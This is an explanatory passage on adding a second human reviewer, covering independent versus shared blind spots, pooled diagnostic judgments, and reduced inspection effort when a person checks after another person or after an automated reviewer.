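If the reviewers miss faults independently, adding a second reviewer is better when one reviewer would otherwise check for more than about 15 minutes. If both are unable to recognize the same fifth of the faults, adding a second reviewer is never better, because the second repeats the set-up time and can't recognize any faults that the first can't. A colleague with different training is therefore likely to add more than one with the same training.

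In one round of *Human-AI Complementarity*, individual raters who had quotations were right about 75% of the hard sentences, and a majority vote of several raters was right about 85%. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019), pooled diagnoses from as few as two physicians were more accurate than individual physicians' diagnoses, and accuracy rose as groups grew to nine.

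Letting either reviewer reject an item catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Pooling several judgments can avoid this. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, found that pooled mammogram readings caught more cancers and produced fewer false alarms than single radiologists did. But *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that when readers differed too much in skill, the group did worse than its best member. An employer who knows which reviewer is best should probably give that person the extra time.

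People may also try less hard when they know that someone else is checking. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had pairs of people search images for rare targets, one after the other. When the second person couldn't see what the first had marked, neither searched less than people working alone. When the marks were visible, the second person spent less time searching than the first. The pairs still found more targets than individuals in both experiments.

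Reviewers may put in less effort without spending less time. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards. Half of them checked boards after a robot, which marked every defect correctly for the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five. These students found 3.3 of the five on average, while students working alone found 4.2, although neither group rushed and both looked at almost all of each board. People who review code after an automated reviewer are in a similar position.
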